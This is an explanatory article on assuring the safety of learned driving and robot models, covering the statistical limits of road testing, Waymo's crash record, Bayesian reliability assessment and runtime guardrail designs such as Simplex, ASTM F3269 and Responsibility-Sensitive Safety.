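Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

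They also examined whether developers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a learned model, because retraining to correct one behaviour can damage another.

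Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Ladkin and Littlewood cite both papers as finding that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough, and they see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone from SIL 2 upwards. If an assessor starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, they should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

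For cars, the best-known figures come from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They used American rates for human drivers in 2013:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
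| what the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the car is better than human drivers, if it is 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before release. However, the last row assumes a car only slightly better than human drivers. If a car caused 80% fewer injuries, developers could show that it was better within about 8 million miles instead of 161 million, because a large difference takes fewer miles to detect.

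### What driverless fleets have shown

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first row. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers these miles, driven in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

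| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Crash between vehicles at an intersection, with injury | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
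| Rear-end crash with injury | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts as if the human rate were known exactly, so they are slightly too narrow.

These numbers are large enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers, including fewer serious crashes and fewer that injure pedestrians or cyclists, but too small to show a difference in deaths. At the national rate, human driving over that distance would lead to about three deaths, and Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. A fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would need nearly 600 million miles for a good chance of proving that it was better. Waymo (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March. The fleet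 is adding about 50 million miles a quarter, so it could reach the required distance around the end of 2027.

At an average of 25 mph, the 271.3 million miles took about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time give a rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour with 95% confidence. That rate is within the SIL 2 band, but it doesn't justify a SIL claim, because a SIL concerns dangerous failures of a safety function, and a car can fail to detect a pedestrian many times before anybody gets hurt.

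### How fair the comparison is

Waymo takes the human baseline from police-reported crashes on surface streets and weights it by where its cars drive. For the any-injury baseline, it adds an estimate for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The airbag and serious-injury baselines have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look a little better than they are. The method passed peer review in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles.

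For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, used descriptions of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged which of these crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where they drove few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes, over a longer period and against a baseline weighted towards the busier streets where its cars drive. The estimated benefit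 in a given city therefore depends a good deal on the method.

Some of the benefit could come from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data for the third quarter of 2026, that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, but it doesn't remove the effect of empty cars from the injury figures.

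The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an earlier study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

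Waymo's record doesn't transfer to another company's model, because it reflects Waymo's whole operation, including the remote staff who help cars interpret unusual situations. Federal rules require other companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, which doesn't require mileage but doesn't measure rates. The mix can mislead readers about safety. Rear-end crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and 17% of those expected with human drivers, but Waymo has about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as expected with human drivers.

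### New software, new places and rare groups

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data for each. Strictly, each release is a different system, so its count should start at zero. The fleet drives about 50 million miles in a quarter, or 2 million hours, which is less than the 3 million failure-free hours needed to show a rate below one failure per million hours.

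A quarter is long enough to show that a release causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, who would cause about 11 over the same distance, but far too short to show that it is as safe as the previous release. At Waymo's past rate, the fleet would average 0.6 of these crashes a quarter. A release three times as dangerous would average 1.7, with an even chance of no more than one, so the company could easily miss the change. Waymo therefore uses its safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and checks that decision against the crash record afterwards. The safety case also has to establish how much of the evidence from one version can be applied to the next.

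A change in the operational design domain has the same effect as new software. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow, so they provide little evidence about safety on freeways or in snow. Even a new city requires new mileage data. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

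An average can also hide a systematic failure that affects few people. Suppose wheelchair users account for one of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected with human drivers, and a driving model hits them at three times the human rate. Three of its seven pedestrian crashes would then involve wheelchair users, and the table would still show a 93% reduction. An assessor therefore needs the totals, the individual crash reports, and tests aimed at such groups.

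### Using simulation to add miles

A simulator can cover millions of miles overnight, but its results are valid only if the model behaves in the simulator as it does on the road. The 3/p rule applies to testing this assumption too. To show with 95% confidence that the simulator misses a dangerous failure in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, engineers would have to reproduce 30,000 real encounters in it and find no missed failures. If they reproduce only 3,000 and find none, they can show only that the rate is below one in 1,000, and simulating more encounters that have no real counterpart won't lower that bound.

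Simulation gives much stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of 14 required competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The simulator would have to overstate the crash rate by a factor of roughly 1,000 for the system to be as safe as that driver. A much smaller error, such as slightly unrealistic glare, could invalidate a claim that a car is ten times safer than human drivers.

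Faster-than-real-time testing helps most with functions that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that, at a tenth of a second per test, a function that receives one input a day could be tested to their 10⁻⁹ target in 1.3 years, while one that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years. A driving model that produces ten trajectories a second would therefore take far longer to test than a protective stop that operates once a day. For both, someone also has to determine whether each output was right.

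Simulation is one of the few current sources of evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it can't reveal mistakes that only a learned model would make, because it covers only crashes that people get into.

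### Why task success is not safety

Robot developers usually report how often a robot completes its task. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This success rate doesn't measure how often the robot is dangerous, because a robot can fail a task harmlessly or endanger someone while completing it.

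Most failed attempts are probably harmless, such as a dropped part or a missed grasp. Some successful attempts may be dangerous, for instance if the robot packs the part correctly but swings its arm past a worker's head. As a measure of safety, the success rate misclassifies both kinds of attempt. It is also a rate per attempt, whereas a safety target is usually a rate per hour. The danger also depends on how often people are within reach.

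Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour and fails at 4% of them, or 2.4 an hour. It would stay below one dangerous failure per million hours only if fewer than one in 2.4 million of these failures were dangerous, and that assumes every success is safe. A trial of 1,000 attempts without a dangerous event would show only that such events occur in fewer than 0.3% of attempts. At 60 attempts an hour, that could still mean one every five or six hours.

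To measure how often the robot does something dangerous, the developer would first have to define a dangerous event, such as contact above a certain force or movement inside a protected zone. The robot would have to log these events during both successful and failed attempts, along with the hours people spent nearby. Raising task success from 96% to 99.9% could leave the number of dangerous movements unchanged.

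### Starting from what the assessor already knows

The zero-failure calculation does not use anything the assessor knew before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" in this calculation means that a system that was not good enough would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the test without failure. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough. A Bayesian calculation does give that probability, but it needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins, and hardly anybody can justify one in full.

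Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a partial prior. The assessor might say, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering target." Many prior distributions fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. If a is the prior confidence, ε the engineering target and b the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, the worst prior puts probability a exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is

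a·e^(−εn) / (a·e^(−εn) + (1 − a)·e^(−bn))

Suppose b is one dangerous failure per ten million hours and ε is a tenth of that. The table shows how many failure-free hours it takes to reach 95% confidence, compared with 30 million under the zero-failure rule.

| Prior confidence that the system meets its target | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 10% | 57 million |

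Strong prior evidence can cut the test to about a quarter of its length, while weak evidence does not shorten it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied CBI to road testing so that assessors could compare its testing requirements with those in the RAND report.

Salako and Muhammad list what can support the prior: independent tests, robustness analyses, a rigorous development process and experience with comparable systems. Experts then turn this evidence into a probability in a formal elicitation procedure. Much of this evidence is missing for a foundation model, because the buyer didn't see the development process and no long record of comparable systems exists. An assessor would find it hard to defend a prior of 90%, and would then gain little from CBI. The record of an earlier version could help, if the developer can argue that the update made the model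 no worse. Another option is staged deployment, in which operating a small fleet provides enough confidence to justify a slightly larger one.

### What a log has to record

In a study from August 2026, Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when the operational record lacks detail. Their example is a monitor that repeatedly decides whether to allow a car's planned movement or intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. One assessor's log gives the type of each failure, while another's gives only the number of failures.

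They proved four theorems on the least confidence each assessor can justify, and illustrated them with invented numbers. The assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in ten billion, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a stated bound. As long as the monitor never fails, not knowing the type of failure makes no difference. If it fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred would need roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type of failure would need 10¹³, about a thousand times as many. At ten decisions a second, 10,000 cars would have to drive continuously for three years to make that many.

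The coarse log thus makes a cautious method too optimistic. In the worst case for the better-informed assessor, a good monitor almost never makes this type of mistake, so a single such mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor cannot set any lower limit on how often each type occurs, confidence drops to zero and no amount of later success restores it. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

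They also relaxed the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a poor monitor can succeed for a very long time if easy conditions persist, such as months of dry weather on the same roads, and such conditions eventually become a better explanation for a long run of successes than a good monitor.

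All these results hold only until conditions change or the software is significantly updated. They also assume that somebody can label each decision correctly. This is hardest after the monitor intervenes, because a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, which brings back the problem of validating the simulator.

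## Building a guardrail around the model

Showing that a model causes fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes millions of hours of operation, and the rate is in question again each time the model is retrained. Engineers can avoid this problem with a guardrail, a separate component that checks the model's outputs or the machine's state and can block, correct or replace an action. If they can specify the guardrail completely, build it with the methods in the standards and show that it prevents the accident whatever the model does, the safety argument no longer depends on the model. ISO 26262 relies on the same idea when it splits an ASIL D requirement into D(D) + QM(D).

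Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the idea in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts a list correctly but cannot prove this for a fast one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. A short program then reads through the result once to check that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

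No such check exists for driving, because nobody can tell whether a steering command is right by looking at it. The designs in the table check a weaker property instead.

| Design | What it checks | On which inputs | Fallback | Parts that carry the integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Whether a simple controller could still recover after the command | Measured state and proposed command | The simple controller | Check, switch and simple controller |
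| Run-time assurance (ASTM F3269) | Whether the aircraft or the complex function is nearing a preset bound | Validated sensor data | One or more recovery functions | Input manager, monitor, switch and recovery functions |
| Doer and checker | Whether a proposed plan breaks a constraint | The plan and a description of the surroundings | A stop, or a corrected command | Checker and stopping path |
| Rule-based envelope | Whether a distance, speed or force is within a calculated limit | Positions and speeds | Braking | Calculation, sensors and brakes |
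| Parallel driving system | Which of two trajectories is safer | Both trajectories and the surroundings | The conventional system's trajectory | Conventional system and arbiter |
| Second learned model as judge | Whether an input or action looks unfamiliar or unsafe | Images, instructions and model outputs | A stop, or a conventional safety function | The conventional function, unless the argument relies on the judge |

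Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 covers the same topic under three headings: detecting trouble and switching to a backup, constraining the model's actions, and running redundant models. A developer can use one of these or combine them.

### Simplex

A Simplex architecture runs a complex controller alongside a simple, verified one. For each command from the complex controller, the decision logic calculates the state that would follow and checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system from there. If the simple controller might not be able to, the logic rejects the command and the simple controller takes over. Otherwise the command goes through, even if it is a poor one.

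The emergency brake described earlier, which needs 18 metres to stop a car from 50 km/h, could serve as the simple controller. If the logic runs ten times a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between checks. When an obstacle is 25 metres ahead, the logic can accept a command to keep going. At 19 metres it must reject that command, because by the next check the car would be 17.6 metres from the obstacle and the brake could no longer stop it in time.

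Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller uses complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

This restriction is a drawback of the design. A driving model may be able to steer through a gap that the emergency brake could not handle, but the guardrail blocks the maneuver. A less capable fallback therefore means the customer can use less of the model's ability.

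Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always gets its processor time, and that it works despite every assumed fault. The first two are what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. The only safe assumption about a foundation model's faults is that it may issue any command at any moment, so the fallback has to work from every state the check allows.

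### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has turned this idea into a standard, ASTM F3269, for unmanned aircraft containing functions that nobody can certify in the usual way. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the thinking behind its second edition, which ASTM approved in July 2021. The standard calls the uncertified part the complex function and surrounds it with four components:

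1. The input manager takes in sensor data, checks the values against each other and against known models of behaviour, and passes on only what it has validated.
2. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's state, the complex function's output, or both with preset limits.
3. The switch determines which component's commands reach the aircraft.
4. The recovery function brings the aircraft to a safe state, for example by levelling off or landing.

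All four components need the assurance level that the complex function would have needed if it had been certifiable. The developer must therefore still meet the strict level, but for components that engineers can specify.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit, because detection, switching and recovery all take time. Suppose a drone must stay above 30 metres and is descending at 5 m/s. If the delays add up to 0.4 seconds, it falls 2 metres before the recovery function takes effect, and another 2.5 metres while decelerating at 5 m/s². The monitor must therefore trigger no lower than 34.5 metres. Crossing the 30-metre limit counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system, even if the complex function caused the descent. Engineers must also decide when the complex function gets control back, since control could otherwise switch back and forth while the drone hovers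 near the threshold.

The coverage rule is probably the most useful part of the standard for an assessor. The developer describes the intended operation in terms such as speed, control authority and sensor range. Every operating point must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. For example, if the recovery function uses a camera to land the drone, and that camera cannot see at night, the developer has to add another recovery function or ban night flights.

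This rule suits a foundation model surprisingly well. Nobody can list everything a person might ask a robot to do, but the robot always has a position, a speed and a force it is applying. A guardrail that limits these quantities works whatever the request was. It does not help when the danger lies in what the robot is doing rather than how it moves, such as pouring bleach into a kettle at a safe speed.

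The best-known system of this kind, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, contains no machine learning. Its complex function is a human pilot, and conventional software takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses this example and describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) has appendices on a machine-learning autopilot and on flight control with a neural network.

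### Doer and checker

In a doer-checker pair, the doer, here the foundation model, proposes a trajectory, and the checker tests it against constraints, such as staying on the road and clear of obstacles, before the car follows it. As in the sorting example, checking a plan is much simpler than finding one, so a conventional program may be able to do the checking. The doer needs no integrity level if the safety argument does not rely on it, but the checker needs one, as does whatever stops the car when the checker rejects a plan.

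Some checkers correct the command instead of rejecting it. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard between a frozen end-to-end driving model and the car's controls. Five rules turn the current situation into numerical limits on the command. If the model's command breaks an active rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies every active rule. Otherwise, the guard leaves the command unchanged. This disturbs the driving less than an emergency stop.

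However, the guard gets its description of the scene from the driving model's outputs. An assessor could certify the five rules, but they would not protect a pedestrian missing from that description. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also feeds some of the learned model's outputs, such as obstacle detections and lane estimates, into the safety layer, though it excludes links that would create dependencies from one cycle to the next. A developer may be tempted to share perception this way because the learned model often perceives the scene more accurately than the checker. A guardrail that shares perception needs separate testing to find out whether it fails together with the model.

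TR 5469 describes several other things a monitor can examine. It can compare the model's inputs with the training data, but simple range checks are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data when the input is an image with millions of values. It can use the model's internal activity or its stated confidence, although classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Monitoring the output can catch dangerous behaviour on familiar inputs as well as strange ones. Whatever the monitor examines, the machine must still be able to reach a safe state after the alarm, and the alarm may come too late for a heavy vehicle at speed.

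A guardrail's own delay can leave little time to act. *Argus* (2025) monitors end-to-end driving models for hazards and takes over when it finds one. Its hazard monitor took 365 milliseconds on average, and correcting the driving took another 12. A car at 20 m/s travels about 7.5 metres in that time, before the brakes begin to respond. Almost all of the delay came from building a map of the surroundings. With perfect information about the scene, the monitor took less than 4 milliseconds.

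### Rule-based envelopes and the safe distance

The simplest way to constrain a model is to cap its output, but TR 5469 warns that simple caps can end up determining how the machine behaves, which removes the benefit of using the model. Suppose a warehouse robot can brake at 1 m/s² and people may come within half a metre of it. Ignoring reaction time, a fixed speed limit has to be 1 m/s for the robot to stop in time, even in an empty hall. If the limit depends on the distance to the nearest person, the robot can travel at 4 m/s when that person is 8 metres away.

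Control engineers generalise this with barrier functions, which define a set of states that the machine never has to leave. For the robot, that set contains every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop. The guarantee holds only for the assumed range of control inputs. Barrier functions are usually conservative, and they do not steer the machine back towards safer states. TR 5469 therefore suggests using them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

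For cars, the best-known envelope is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They note that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by others cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. RSS instead formalises a duty of care, so that a car that follows the rules does not cause a collision. The rules also have to permit reasonably agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

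The first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets out the formula for the distance this requires:

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car may brake at up to B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

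Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

or about two seconds of driving. Whenever the gap is smaller, the guardrail has to make the car respond as the rule prescribes, whatever the model wants.

Most of that distance comes from the assumption that the front car can brake twice as hard as the rear car. If both braked at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough. A developer who wants the car to follow more closely can therefore assume more favourable values, so an assessor should check these assumptions at least as carefully as the code.

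Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way of breaking the goal of safety into checkable conditions, rather than a way of driving. Collision avoidance then follows as a theorem, but only under the stated assumptions. For example, on a wet road where the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², the safe distance is 58.8 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres may hit the one in front. The theorem also takes the distance as given, so the sensors that measure it and the brakes that respond to it need an integrity level too.

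### A parallel driving system

When a checker rejects a plan, the car usually has to stop, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. A conventional driving system running in parallel avoids this by always having a complete trajectory ready. An arbiter compares that trajectory with the model's and sends one of them to the controls.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) describes two earlier designs. Lyft's SafetyNet combined a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer, and InterFuser used interpretable outputs of its network to restrict the network's actions to a safe set. Neither ran two synchronized output paths in parallel.

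The arbiter is the difficult part. If it always chooses the conventional system when the two disagree, the car will handle an overturned trailer no better than a conventional car, but if it always chooses the model, the conventional system gives no protection. The arbiter therefore needs its own criterion, such as the RSS distance, and its own information about the surroundings. The conventional system must also be good enough to drive safely by itself for as long as it has control. Developers adopted end-to-end models partly because conventional systems that good are hard to build.

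Running several learned models and letting them vote removes the need for a conventional system. TR 5469 recommends making the models diverse, for instance by using different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. Voting works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is in the marked zone, but works badly for trajectories. One model may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the average of the two trajectories goes straight into it.

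Mobileye has described a design that it calls primary, guardian and fallback. The guardian only checks whether the primary system's answer is valid. If it finds the answer invalid, the car uses the fallback's answer. A wrong answer gets through only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, that happens about three times in a million.

### A second learned model as judge

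Conventional checks can't recognise that a robot is about to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove. A second learned model might, since it can interpret an image and an instruction together. It can also look for inputs unlike those in the training data. TR 5469 gives the example of a simpler network that learns from the main model's outputs and labelled data to predict how far to trust a given output.

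Under TR 5469, a developer may use a learned monitor but should justify the monitor's independence from the main model. The monitor also raises all the certification problems of the model it checks. If it decides by itself whether to stop the robot, it is part of the safety function, at usage level A1. If it is a large language model with open-ended inputs, it probably belongs in class III, where no known methods apply.

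A judge is easier to defend when it is an extra layer in front of a conventional guardrail. The safety argument can then be made without relying on the judge, provided the judge can only add stops and never cancel them.

### How often the guardrail may fail

Suppose the model issues one unsafe command per 100 hours and the machine runs 4,000 hours a year. The guardrail has to act 40 times a year, so it operates in high-demand mode. If its target is one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for SIL 2, the fraction p of unsafe commands that the guardrail may miss follows from

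(1/100) × p ≤ 1/1,000,000, so p ≤ 1/10,000

A better model makes the guardrail's job easier:

| Hours between unsafe commands | Demands per year | Unsafe commands the guardrail may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | 40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 100 |

The last row falls under low demand, where 1 in 100 is also the upper limit for SIL 2. But a developer can use the lower rows only with good evidence of how often the model issues unsafe commands, and that rate may change with the next update or a new way of phrasing requests.

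The 1 in 10,000 has to cover every way an unsafe command could cause harm, including when the sensors don't detect a person, the guardrail triggers too late or the brakes slip on a wet floor. It also has to cover broken electronics, and because demands are this frequent, the hardware's failure rate counts in full. If the hardware fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, that leaves 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for everything else, so the guardrail may miss only 6 unsafe commands in 100,000.

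To demonstrate a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the developer has to show that the guardrail catches 30,000 unsafe commands in a row. At 40 a year, one machine would take 750 years to produce that many. Engineers can inject unsafe commands on a test rig instead, but they have to show that these resemble the ones the model issues in operation.

False alarms limit how cautious the guardrail can be. If it checks ten times a second, it makes 144 million checks a year. One false alarm per million checks would cause 144 needless stops, more than three for every justified one. The first edition of F3269, from 2017, advised manufacturers to minimise such alarms because they undermine users' confidence. ASTM removed that passage from the scope in 2021, but the problem remains. An operator who has to restart a robot every other day will look for a way to switch the guardrail off.

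A learned judge that stopped 90% of unsafe commands would reduce the demands on the guardrail from 40 a year to 4. The developer could then claim the easier target of 1 in 1,000, but only after proving that the judge stops 90%. The unsafe commands that the judge misses might also be the hardest for the guardrail to stop.

### What companies use in cars

Guan and colleagues note that most published work on end-to-end driving offers better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and they expect practical systems to need run-time mechanisms that constrain or monitor the learned planner. The chip maker NVIDIA has published the most detailed commercial example. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system paired with a parallel conventional safety system, with redundancy in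 sensing, planning and execution. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* reports that the new S-Class uses the same arrangement, with redundant computers, cameras, radar and lidar. Mercedes intends the S-Class to support driverless taxi services later.

In June 2026 NVIDIA described Halos OS, the software platform beneath these systems. Its lowest layer is an operating system that complies with ASIL D, with a hypervisor that isolates safety-critical functions from other software. The middle layer provides standard interfaces to the sensors and the rest of the vehicle. The top layer contains deterministic, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, and car makers can run end-to-end models alongside them, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo. The operating system's ASIL D rating supports the claim that a faulty model can't corrupt the emergency braking function,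 but not the claim that the function will detect every pedestrian.

NVIDIA's own descriptions give little detail about how the car chooses between its two driving systems. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. Spyrosoft's *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a blog post from a software supplier, says that both systems produce trajectories, an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one, and a mathematical rule called the Safety Force Field sets an outer limit. If this is accurate, an assessor would want to know how the arbiter weighs comfort against safety, and which perception system supplies the positions for the Safety Force Field.

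NVIDIA also uses the word "guardrail" more broadly than safety engineers do. It applies the word to measures at design time, deployment time and validation time, including training and simulation. Only guardrails that operate in the vehicle can stop an unsafe command.

The deployment of driverless cars is still at an early stage. In October 2026, Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of the European robotaxi, van and lorry projects on NVIDIA's platform was yet a full commercial service, and that most still needed regulatory approval.

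Waymo's cars already drive without anyone at the wheel. In late 2025 the company described an onboard layer that validates the trajectories its foundation model generates, and said that the model's structured outputs, such as objects and road layout, help with this validation. This is a doer-checker arrangement, and it raises the same question about shared perception. The British company Wayve supplies a learned driver to car makers. Nissan has announced that it will combine this driver with its own lidar-based perception. The lidar could give a guardrail an independent view of obstacles if its data reach the guardrail without passing through the learned driver.

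### What companies use in robots

NVIDIA extended Halos to robots in June 2026. Its IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power supply, clock and connections, which NVIDIA rates as capable of SIL 3. A reference design for warehouses uses this processor together with cameras mounted around the building:

- A learned perception system tracks people and vehicles and reports events, such as a person entering a loading area.
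- A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
- An integrator combines reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
- A decision program on the safety island can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily mute its onboard safety functions.

The decision program is a finite state machine, meaning it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Engineers can test every transition. If the monitor reports a problem with the images, the program reactivates the robot's own safety functions.

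NVIDIA's main example is a forklift loading a trailer. Its onboard sensors mistake the trailer walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area, the decision program mutes the onboard safety system. When a worker steps into the area, the program switches it back on. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept.

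In most designs, a learned component can only add protection, so its mistakes cause delays. With muting, the forklift's protection stays off if the perception system misses a worker. The network is therefore part of the safety function, at usage level A1, and the developer has to prove how rarely it misses someone. A SIL 3 processor cannot compensate for a worker the network fails to report. The safety argument would be much easier to make if the developer used the same cameras only to slow or stop the forklift, but the forklift would still move slowly inside trailers.

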